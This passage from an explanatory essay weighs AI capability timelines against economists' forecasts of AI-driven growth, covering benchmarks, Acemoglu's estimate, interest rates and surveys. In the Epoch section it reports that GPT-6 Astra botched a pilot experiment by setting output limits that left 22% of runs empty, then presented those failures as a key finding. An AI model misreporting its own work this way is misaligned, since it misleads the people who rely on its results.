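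### Benchmarks and real work

The surveys record dates but few reasons. Perhaps the most common argument for a late date is that benchmarks make AI look closer to replacing people than it is. Benchmarks tend to use tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models to score well on these tests. A real job also involves finding out what the task requires, deciding what matters and noticing when something has gone wrong.

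Epoch AI tested this by giving six leading models tasks that its employees do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). It graded the results by the standards it applies to people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these results if an employee had submitted it, and the models may have met mostly the easier requirements, so the score doesn't mean AI is two-thirds of the way to doing the work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' output so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. An employee who did that would have wasted the experiment and misled anyone who relied on the finding.

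*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which Epoch published in November, tested newer models and found that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. The results directly support the argument because GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

But the same test shows why the argument has weakened. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%, against 65% for Fable 5.1 a few weeks earlier, if the two rounds are comparable. And the finding that AI failed every task is partly a result of how Epoch chose the tasks, because a test that drops tasks once AI can do them will keep showing failure on the rest. Hong and colleagues had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.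 Even Anson Ho, an Epoch researcher who had earlier tried to automate his own job and found that AI failed at every task, forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

Paid freelance work provides similar evidence. The Remote Labor Index covers projects in fields such as architecture, animation, data analysis and web design. Human judges compare the AI's work with a professional's and decide whether a client would accept it. When the index came out, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026, about twice the rate of the next-best model. AI still failed on more than four projects in five, so benchmarks overstate what it can do at work. But its success rate had risen more than sixfold, so the gap between benchmarks and real work is a weak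 reason to expect a delay of decades.

### Learning on the job

A new employee is often not very useful in the first week, but improves by remembering corrections, learning how colleagues work and building up knowledge that nobody has written down. Today's models do this poorly. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had argued for a year and a half that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work.

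Yet he no longer expects this weakness to last long. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) explains why, by November, he expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. AI had progressed very fast in fields where its answers can be checked, and he concluded that it might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. Those systems could then make many years of progress in one.

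Patel's change of mind shows that the argument now depends on whether AI must learn on the job before it can do good AI research. If it must, poor learning could delay everything else. If it can do the research without that ability, it might discover how to add it. METR's finding that AI had sped up research at Anthropic suggests that models can contribute a lot without learning as people do. The finding is weaker evidence that they can do all of the research, which includes choosing directions and judging results that no automatic test can score.

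Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI, thinks its remaining weaknesses have become harder to describe. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), he calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, which he defines as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. AI still falls well behind people on important parts of many tasks, though the gaps are no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts. His definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. Someone could agree with Mollick about Fable 5.2 and still expect AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it to take many years.

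### Physical skill

Robots are further behind than software. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers expected it to be 17 years before a machine could install the electrical wiring in a new home. In December 2025, Bouchard noted that forecasters on Metaculus, who tend to expect fast progress in AI, did not expect robots that could do various household chores until mid-2032.

Physical skill is probably the best remaining reason to expect the automation of all work to come late. Even if an AI system could give correct instructions for wiring a house, the job would still require a machine with the dexterity to do it, and that machine would put electricians out of work only if it cost less than they do. But physical skill cannot explain the LEAP panel's median of 2050, because the panel's definition leaves out physical tasks. People who cite robots as a reason to doubt early AGI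 often mean something different by AGI than technologists do.

### Limits to scaling

Some researchers think the methods behind recent progress are reaching their limits. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), based at Stanford University, asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) describes the panel's latest conclusions, published in November. The 12 panellists credit the main advances of the past five years to scaling, or building AI with ever more data and computing power. They say there is now a shortage of new, high-quality data for scaling, and that computing power for the most advanced models costs too much.

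Many researchers doubt that scaling will produce AGI. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. But someone with that view can still expect AGI soon if they expect new approaches soon. The AI100 panel expects developers to turn to smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time for reasoning.

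That shift had already begun with reasoning models, which Epoch AI credits with speeding up progress. So the claim that a shortage of data will soon stall AI looks weaker than it did a few years ago. The cost of computing power is a more serious obstacle, because automated researchers would also need computing power for their experiments.

### Ege Erdil's case for 2040

Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, bases his case partly on this obstacle. He debated Daniel Kokotajlo on 27 November 2026 in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50%.

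Erdil says the disagreement is mainly over the "software-only singularity", a scenario in which AI keeps speeding up its own development with a fixed supply of computing power and a roughly fixed supply of data that AI did not generate. Some technologists expect this to produce perhaps ten years of progress in six months, which would require the process to continue until efficiency had improved by many orders of magnitude. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to be very confident that it will.

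The loop could slow to a stop if each round of improvements is smaller than the last. Suppose, as a made-up example, that doubling the research effort produces improvements worth only 0.7 of another doubling, because researchers find the easiest improvements first. The next round yields 0.49 of a doubling and the one after that 0.34. Including the first doubling, the series adds up to about 3.3 doublings, or a tenfold gain. If each round instead yields a full doubling or more, progress continues until something else stops it.

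Kokotajlo replied that AI companies seem close to automating the whole research process. He thinks this is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot, though he is less sure of that. As a result, he expects current weaknesses, such as models needing a lot of data to learn, to disappear fairly quickly.

METR's evidence from Anthropic supports the first step of Kokotajlo's argument more than the second. Someone could accept METR's estimate and still doubt, as Erdil does, that the speed-up would last if computing power stopped growing.

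Even so, Erdil's own timeline appears to have shortened a lot. When he was launching Mechanize, he gave Patel an interview with a section titled "AGI will take another 3 decades". He now puts full automation, which is at least as demanding a target as AGI, 14 years away. Patel had expected a debate, but found that the two men agreed on much more than he had thought and that their probabilities were not very far apart.

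Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games store, and control robots well enough to do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that same year. If robots still can't do such jobs at that speed by the end of 2027, even Erdil will have been too optimistic about physical work.

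## Why cautious economists expect slow change even from very capable AI

Moll and Imas accept most of what technologists say about AI progress but still expect growth of only 4–5% a year. They doubt that even an explosion in capabilities will produce anything like the "economic doublings" that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, tells people to expect in the 2030s. Their claim covers only the next 10–15 years.

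They also accept that growth theory allows for an explosion. In a textbook model, adding machines without adding workers brings smaller and smaller gains, because there are too few people to work with them. If machines can do the workers' jobs too, that limit disappears. In the simplest version, output is proportional to capital, and the economy's growth rate is

*g* = *sA* − *δ*

where *s* is the share of output that people invest, *A* is the yearly output from each dollar of capital, and *δ* is the share of capital that wears out each year. If a dollar of capital produces 40 cents a year, people invest half of all output and 5% of capital wears out, the economy grows by 15% a year. If they invest only a fifth, it grows by 3%. Moll and Imas think that models like this are correct as mathematics but depend on conditions that the real economy is unlikely to meet soon.

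### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, who won the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024), he calculated that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) by at most 0.66% over ten years. TFP is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. American TFP has grown by about 1–1.5% a year in recent decades, according to *谁想体验一把集体失业？* (梁, 2026), so Acemoglu's ten-year figure equals roughly six months of ordinary growth.

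MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the four numbers Acemoglu multiplied with those that two other economists, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, used in the same formula in the same year.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
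| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the value produced | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

The first two inputs mean that AI affects 4.6% of the economy's tasks (0.20 × 0.23). The cost saving applies only to labour, so the total cost of those tasks falls by about 14.4% (0.27 × 0.535). Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%.

Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, explains why multiplication is enough. Suppose that bookkeeping costs 2% of GDP and new software makes it 10% cheaper. The economy can keep the same books and has resources worth 0.2% of GDP left over, so productivity rises by 0.2%. In a competitive economy, the bookkeepers who change jobs produce about as much in their new work as they did in the old, so moving them adds almost nothing more. In general,

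growth in TFP = sum over all tasks of (the task's share of GDP × its productivity growth)

A large improvement in a small part of the economy therefore adds little to total output. But the theorem is exact only for small changes, because a large fall in a task's cost also changes its share of GDP. Acemoglu's calculation, moreover, covers only savings on tasks that people already do. If AI invents new products or speeds up science, as technologists expect, those gains would add to his estimate.

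Advances in AI have probably made at least two of Acemoglu's inputs too low. In Fortune's *MIT economist markets overestimated AI driven productivity gains* (2024), he argued that helping doctors would take much more reliable models, not "gimmicks such as large language models that can write Shakespearean sonnets". Models that solve open problems in mathematics and do days of software work can surely affect more than 20% of the economy's tasks, and in software they probably save more than 27% of the cost. The share of tasks that are profitable to automate is harder to judge. Carollo and colleagues found light use of AI, but that may be because firms are slow to adopt it rather than because it would be unprofitable.

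Aghion and Bunel's inputs give a result ten times larger, about 0.7 percentage points a year. Even that would lift growth from 2% to less than 3%. Under still more generous assumptions, AI affects 60% of tasks, all of them are profitable to automate, and the saving is 50%. TFP then rises by 17% over the decade, or 1.6 points a year. Firms would also install more capital, which TFP leaves out, so total growth might reach the 4–5% that Moll and Imas suggest. The formula would give double-digit growth only if gains of this size came within a few years or if it included effects that Acemoglu left out.

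Other estimates are in the same range. In September 2026 Aghion, by then a Nobel laureate, said AI could add about 1.08 points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, as reported in 第一财经's *诺奖得主阿吉翁：AI有望使生产率增速每年提高1.08个百分点* (2026). The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimates gains of 0.2–0.4 points a year if firms adopt AI slowly, and up to 1.3 points if adoption is as fast as it was for mobile phones and AI's abilities expand, according to Conversable Economist's *AI and future growth* (2026). Labour productivity in the G7 countries grew by only 0.6% a year between 2014 and 2023, so an extra 1.3 points would roughly triple that rate.

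Acemoglu doesn't appear to have published a revised figure. The journal version of his paper, *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), uses the same method. In October 2026 he wrote that there was "no doubt" that AI models had impressive capabilities, but suggested that the companies may be creating "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence (Gans, 2026, *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*). That argument is about the kind of AI being built and doesn't update his inputs. The 0.66% figure is best treated as an estimate for AI as of about 2023.

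### How long earlier technologies took

Acemoglu's formula gives the size of the gain but little indication of when it will arrive. To judge the timing, economists often look to electricity. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882. At first, many factory owners replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. They gained much more once they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, often in a new building. Productivity in American manufacturing did not surge until the 1920s, about forty years after Edison's station opened.

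Computers followed a similar path. Intel began selling microprocessors in 1971. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics, a puzzle now called the Solow paradox. By one estimate, computers first made a clear contribution to productivity in the mid-1990s, about 25 years after the microprocessor.

American income per person has grown steadily at about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electricity, semiconductors and the internet arrived, the Stanford economist Charles Jones points out in *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of his article. One explanation is that each new technology made up for the fading contribution of an older one. If AI does the same, it could transform daily life while growth stays near 2%. But Jones thinks AI may be different, because earlier machines took over physical work or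 a few narrow mental tasks, which made human intelligence more valuable, whereas AI could replace that intelligence.

Part of the delay may be a measurement problem. The IMF (2026) warns that GDP currently overstates AI's immediate contribution because it includes the huge spending on equipment, but understates AI's wider effect because it misses much of the resulting gain in productivity. The same problem hid some of the early gains from computers.

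Technologists reply that AI should spread faster than electricity did because it is software delivered over connections that firms already have. In Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, the analyst Azeem Azhar puts AI revenue at $175 billion a year as of June 2026 and says it is growing about three times as fast as revenue did in earlier waves such as mobile and cloud computing. If the 25-year lag for computers shrank by the same factor, it would be about eight years, and AI launched in 2022 would show up clearly in productivity around 2031. This estimate is rough because revenue measures what customers pay for AI, not how much they have reorganised their work around it.

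AI might also shorten the reorganisation. Electrification was slow partly because few engineers and managers knew how to redesign a factory. A capable AI could study how an office works, rewrite its old software and train its staff, in thousands of firms at once. But other causes of delay would remain. Economists interviewed for Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* pointed out that power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build. Customers, regulators and trade unions may also resist a reorganisation even if an AI has planned it well.

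### What double-digit growth would require

Moll and Imas list five assumptions that they say must all hold for AI to bring double-digit growth soon. The most basic is that automation is fast and reaches the whole economy. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, illustrates how fast it would have to be. In its model, growth reaches 15% in 2030 only in an "extreme" scenario, in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. In the "modest" scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. Most firms still made little use of AI in 2026, so the extreme scenario would require them to change within about four years. AI may well become capable enough in that time, but few large organisations have changed that quickly.

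For AI to raise GDP greatly, people must also keep spending heavily on whatever it automates. As a product gets cheaper, people may spend less on it in total, and further improvements then matter less to GDP, as Hulten's theorem implies. Smartphones have thousands of times the processing power of the biggest computers of the 1960s, yet the telecoms sector's share of GDP has hardly changed, as the economist Martin Feldstein observed in 2017 (Gulf Times, *AI will not supercharge GDP growth*). People would still pay for things that AI had not made cheap. Moll and Imas mention messy jobs, services where customers want a human, and scarce physical inputs.

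In one illustration by Jones, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which accounts for half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19% (Conversable Economist, 2026, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*). Spread over 15 years, that adds about 1.2 percentage points to annual growth. Jones's work with Chris Tonetti suggests that explosive growth could still come, but delayed by 75 years, because some tasks would remain slow (Princeton BCF, 2026). Both results depend on how easily cheap tasks can replace expensive ones, and on how soon robots can do the physical work.

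Some of the work that AI makes cheaper may add nothing to output. If competing companies all use AI to write more persuasive advertisements, they may each end up with the same customers as before. Their marketing departments would be far more productive, but consumers would be no better off. GDP can also miss benefits, such as free medical advice that saves someone a visit to the doctor, so slow GDP growth would not prove that AI had done little good.

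Someone must buy the extra output, and firms must invest to produce it. Workers who lose their jobs to AI have less to spend, and the owners of AI companies may not spend enough to make up the difference. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas concludes that this shortfall in spending probably won't make the economy shrink, because the necessary conditions are too extreme, but that it could push growth towards the low end of current forecasts. He adds that governments have tools to counteract the shortfall.

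Investment may matter even more. A model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde gives annual growth of either 11.7% or 2.2% from automation, depending on how people's saving responds, according to EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026). Growth also depends on saving in the formula for *g* above. Once machines can do all the work, growth depends on how fast people build more machines, which requires saving output they could have consumed. Investors are now putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres, which suggests they are willing to do this, at least while they expect high returns.

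Theories that predict explosive growth also assume that AI causes no costly cyber incidents. This seems the least important of the five assumptions. American GDP is about $32 trillion, so attacks that cut output by 2% would cost about $640 billion and reduce growth by two points in one year. Damage that stayed at 2% of GDP in later years would keep output lower but would not reduce growth again. Annual damage would have to rise to about 10% of GDP by the fifth year to take two points off growth every year for five years. Fear of attacks could do more harm than the attacks if it made banks, hospitals and power companies keep AI out of their main systems.

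The remaining assumption is that AI automates research and so makes technology advance explosively. METR's report on Anthropic offers some evidence for this within AI research, but double-digit growth would require faster progress across the economy, including in fields like energy and medicine where experiments take time. New ideas also get harder to find. FAI's *The limits to explosive growth* cites an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so research effort has to double in that time to keep technology advancing at the same rate. If technology advanced ten times as fast, researchers would use up the easy ideas ten times as fast, and effort would have to double about every 16 months. AI companies have expanded their computing power faster than that, so research effort could grow this quickly for a while, but that would be hard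 to sustain if progress also required more laboratories, clinical trials and prototypes.

On the other side, World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a model in which automating 13% of tasks is enough for explosive growth, and 8% is enough to double the long-run growth rate. The economists who built it say the 13% figure may seem surprisingly low and depends on simplifying assumptions. Their model rules out bottlenecks, so a large supply of AI workers can make up for slow progress in the tasks that only people can do. With bottlenecks, growth from AI would trail off.

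A list of five necessary conditions can make an outcome look less likely than it is. If each had a 70% chance and they were independent, the chance that all five hold would be only 17%. But they are not independent, because an AI that could automate research could also design better robots and help firms adopt them. The conditions also don't all have to hold completely, since very fast technological progress might bring growth above 10% even if customers still insisted on human nurses and teachers. Moll and Imas have good reasons to doubt each step, especially within 10–15 years, but the list alone doesn't show that double-digit growth is extremely unlikely.

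### Moll's bet

In August 2026, Moll bet $40,000 on his view and Andrew Ho bet $200,000 on the same side, against a combined $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if American real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above the highest quarterly figure from at least a year earlier. The comparison is with a previous peak, so a rebound from a recession would not count.

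The odds are four to one, so Moll should accept if he thinks the chance of such a year is below 20%, and MacAskill should accept if he thinks it is higher. MacAskill's side may need to be somewhat more confident, because money would probably be worth less to them in a world that had suddenly become much richer. Moll has agreed that if MacAskill wins, the $40,000 will go to a charity working on AI safety or other existential risks.

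The bet seemed to have grown by November. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports that Moll stood to lose $80,000 or win $20,000, and that Dwarkesh Patel had joined MacAskill's side and the economist Robin Hanson had joined Moll's.

The bet will settle only part of the dispute. Moll would win if income per person grew by 12% a year from 2029 to 2033, even though he and Imas had called growth above 10% extremely unlikely. He would also win if AI added nothing to growth. Because he would win whether growth was 2% or 5%, the result won't show which was the better forecast.

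### What interest rates imply

Investors also bet on future growth, on a far larger scale, when they buy government bonds. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save today, and some will want to borrow against their future income. If most people expected this, borrowers would have to offer high interest rates to attract any savings. Economists often summarise the argument as

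*r* = *ρ* + *θg*

where *r* is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), *ρ* measures people's impatience, *g* is the growth in consumption that they expect, and *θ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. With *ρ* at 1% and *θ* at 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and expected growth of 10% gives 11%. If *θ* is 2, the two rates are 5% and 21%.

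Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, apply this reasoning to AI and add that fear of extinction would also raise real interest rates, because people who doubt they will be alive in thirty years have little reason to save for then. Rates should therefore be high whether investors expect AI to make everyone rich or to kill everyone. In an earlier post, Chow and colleagues noted that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

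In 2026 the American government could still borrow for 30 years at a real rate of about 2.7%. With the same values of *ρ* and *θ* as in the first example, that rate corresponds to expected growth of 1.7% a year, which is too low to include a boom.

But the argument is much stronger against the view that investors are confident of a boom than against the view that they see a serious chance of one. Suppose investors expect growth of 2% for ten years, followed by twenty years of either 2% or 10%. A bond pays the same amount in both cases, but investors value the payment far more if growth stays slow, because they will be poorer. The bond's price therefore depends mostly on the slow-growth case.

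| Chance of the boom | Real yield on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 4.7% |
| 100% | 8.3% |

A 20% chance of a boom, the break-even point in Moll's bet, raises the yield by only 0.6 points. Economists don't know *ρ* and *θ* accurately enough to detect a difference that small. A yield of 2.7% is strong evidence that investors as a group are not certain of double-digit growth by the late 2030s, but much weaker evidence about whether they consider it possible.

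The formula also has a mixed record. Several studies of short-term real rates found only a modest or even a negative relationship with growth. Chow and colleagues studied longer-term rates in several countries and found the positive relationship the theory predicts, according to the review of this research in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025).

Andrews and Farboodi then tested how bond investors react to news about AI, using 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell around these releases, by more than 0.1 points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields should have risen if investors took each release as a sign of faster growth. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters moved their date for AGI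 earlier, so investors seem to have been responding to good news about AI progress.

In Andrews and Farboodi's basic model, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. Neither is what one would expect from investors who have just become more optimistic about AI. The effects also look too large. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) calculates from an early version of the study that the releases of 2023 and 2024 together lowered long-term yields by 1.5 points, when the average yield was about 4.25%. Investors may have been reacting partly to other news, although the pattern mostly survived Andrews and Farboodi's tests of many such explanations.

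Yields might also fall because investors expect AI to make the government more able to repay its debts. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* estimates that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth would make American government debt worth $1.3 trillion more and, if markets took full account of it, would lower yields by about 0.7 points. In the formula above, the same extra growth raises the real rate by only 0.1 or 0.2 points, so a small improvement in growth could push yields down overall. If investors were sure of a boom, however, yields would still rise, because debt can only become so safe, while expected growth of 10% would raise rates by eight points or more.

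Another possibility is that the people who buy bonds are not the people who expect to gain from AI. Good news about AI makes shareholders richer, but households that rely on wages and hold safe assets may expect to be worse off, and so save more and accept lower yields. Wealthy shareholders also tend to save much of what they gain, which increases demand for bonds. Andrews and Farboodi discuss both explanations and say they cannot tell from their data which is right. If either is correct, interest rates can be low even when the economy is growing rapidly, provided that the gains are concentrated among a minority.

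Markets may also be wrong. An investor who is sure that interest rates will rise can bet against long-term bonds, but may lose money for many years before making a profit. That profit would be worth little if AI had made everyone rich, and nothing if it had killed everyone, so few investors have a strong reason to correct the mistake, even if they notice it.

Managers of the largest American technology firms seem to expect much faster growth than bond yields imply. *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) estimates what these firms must believe to justify their spending on AI. Together with the industry's forecasts, that spending implies high expected GDP growth, though with a lot of uncertainty. The managers know more about AI than most bondholders do, but they may be overoptimistic, or spending mainly to avoid falling behind their rivals.

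## Where the disagreement lies, according to surveys and structured debates

Moll and Imas disagree with technologists mainly about economics, not about how capable AI will become, and it matters how many economists share their view. If most economists expect weaker AI than technologists do, the two groups should move closer together as better models appear. But if most think even very powerful AI would raise growth only modestly, the two groups could agree completely about AI's capabilities and still argue about its economic effects for years.

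### Cunningham's collection of forecasts

The economist Tom Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, collected published forecasts of how much AI would affect growth over the next decade. AI insiders mostly gave figures of 3–30% a year, and economists mostly below 3%. Amodei's 10–15% is well inside the insiders' range. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is at the top of it. He wrote that the decade ahead "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond". Moll and Imas give Sholto Douglas's remark about "economic doublings" its most extreme reading, growth of 100% a year. An economy that doubled twice during the 2030s would need to grow by only about 15% a year.

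Cunningham concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". He thinks the camps have similar views on how quickly firms adopt new technology and how well machines can substitute for people, but expect very different AI systems.

The best evidence for this is that economists' own models produce very fast growth when economists assume very large advances in AI. In 2023 Anton Korinek and two co-authors estimated that AI could add about 2.8 percentage points to annual growth. They assumed that AI would make cognitive workers 30% more productive over ten years and that these workers produce 60% of output, which gives a gain of 18%, or roughly 1.8 points a year. Faster innovation added another point. A year later Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled an economy in which machines can do all work within 20 years, and growth reached 18% a year. The higher figure comes from assuming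 far more capable AI, not from a more optimistic view of how economies work.

Many of the low forecasts also assume quite limited AI. Goldman Sachs's estimate of 1.5 points a year left out physical work and any task above level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty. Some of the low forecasts share inputs, so they represent fewer independent opinions than their number suggests. An IMF study of Europe used almost the same inputs as Acemoglu, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, an American research group, used his figure for the share of tasks that are profitable to automate.

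But a model shows what follows from its assumptions, which may differ from what its author expects to happen. Cunningham's list includes a model from Epoch AI that predicts growth of 30% a year by 2035. Its lead author, Ege Erdil, said he did not personally predict such growth within ten years. To find out what people believe, researchers have to ask them about AI and the economy separately.

### A survey with three scenarios

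Ezra Karger, Otto Kuusela and colleagues ran a survey for the Forecasting Research Institute between October 2025 and February 2026. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy (the "AI experts"), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Each person gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. They then forecast the economy, first based on everything they believed and then assuming each scenario in turn.

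The scenarios resemble those in the institute's LEAP survey. In the moderate one, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take a person five days, and robots can wash dishes as fast as people. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive. AI counts as having an ability only if it is as cheap and reliable as a person. The scenarios describe what AI can do, so respondents had to judge how fast firms would adopt it.

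Economists on average gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid progress in AI (47.4% for moderate and 14% for rapid). Yet their forecasts for economic growth, like everyone else's, were close to the recent average of 2.4%.

| Group | Median growth, 2025–2029 | Median growth, 2045–2049 | Median for 2045–2049 if progress is rapid | Middle half of answers if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
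| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 3.0–4.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 3.1–10.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 2.6–5.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 3.1–7.0% |

A forecast of 2.5% is higher than most official and private forecasts for the late 2020s, which are around 2%. In the rapid scenario, the American economy would be 25% larger by 2050 than in the economists' main forecast, and the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62.6% to 55%. The economists expected that share to fall to 58.3% anyway, partly because the population is ageing.

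These answers are hard to reconcile with Cunningham's conclusion. When told to assume very strong AI, the median economist added one percentage point to their growth forecast, even for the period 15 to 20 years after AI had passed people at most tasks. If economists gave low forecasts only because they expected weak AI, this assumption should have moved them most of the way to the insiders' figures.

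### How the researchers split up the disagreement

The survey also measured how much of the disagreement came from each source. Suppose one forecaster, Ana, expects growth of 2% if AI progress is slow and 3% if it is fast, and gives the fast scenario a 10% chance. Another, Ben, expects 3% and 4%, and gives the fast scenario a 30% chance. Ana's overall forecast is therefore 2.1% (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3), and Ben's is 3.3% (0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 4).

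Their growth forecasts differ by 1.2 points. One point comes from a disagreement about economics, because Ben expects growth to be a point higher whatever happens with AI. The other 0.2 points come from a disagreement about AI, because Ben thinks the fast scenario is 20 percentage points more likely and both think that scenario would add one point to growth.

Real forecasters are also unsure of their own answers. Suppose that, within each scenario, Ana and Ben both think growth could easily turn out a point higher or lower than their best guess (a standard deviation of one point). We pick one of them at random, draw a scenario using that person's probabilities, and then draw a growth rate from that person's forecast for the scenario. If we repeat this many times, the growth rates will vary for four reasons. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is a convenient measure of this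 spread because the four parts add up to the total.

| Source of the spread | Ana and Ben | The survey's economists, growth to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Each person is unsure about growth within a scenario | 66% | 78.7% |
| People expect different growth in the same scenario | 16% | 16.1% |
| Each person is unsure which scenario will happen | 17% | 4.9% |
| People give the scenarios different probabilities | 1% | 0.3% |

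Only the second and fourth rows measure disagreement, since the other two measure people's doubts about their own forecasts. Among the economists, disagreement about growth in a given scenario accounted for 16.1% of the variance, while disagreement about the scenarios' probabilities accounted for 0.3%. The split for 2050 was similar, at 19.4% and 0.3%. The authors concluded, contrary to Cunningham, that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy.

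The ratio of 16.1 to 0.3 exaggerates the difference because variance is calculated from squared deviations. In growth rates, economists typically differed by about 0.6 percentage points because of their views about economics and 0.08 points because of their views about AI, which is still a large ratio of about seven to one.

The fourth row is also small because economists think rapid progress would add only about one point to growth. They disagree quite a lot about how likely rapid progress is. A quarter of them gave it a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But with so small an effect on growth, that difference of 13 percentage points changes a growth forecast by only 0.13 points. If they thought rapid progress would add ten points, the same difference would change the forecast by 1.3 points, and Cunningham's explanation would look much better. The decomposition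 therefore mostly restates the main result, that economists expect even rapid progress to have a modest effect on growth.

The survey also makes the two camps look less like camps. In the rapid scenario, the median AI expert expected growth 1.8 points higher than the median economist did. But the middle half of AI experts' answers stretched from 3.1% to 10%, a range nearly four times as wide. A quarter of them expected growth of 10% or more, much as Amodei does, and another quarter expected about 3% or less, which is below the median economist. Someone's profession is a poor guide to their forecast. (The groups differed more over policy: 57% of the public supported a government job guarantee, but only 14% of economists did.)

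### Whether the sample or the scenarios explain the result

The respondents may not represent their professions well. The researchers invited 4,866 experts, and about 3% completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. They had hoped to recruit about 50 well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates, but only two ended up in the sample. Only 27 of the AI experts worked in the industry. People like Amodei and Aschenbrenner, whose forecasts made the dispute famous, are a small minority even among AI experts, and a survey of this size could easily miss most of them.

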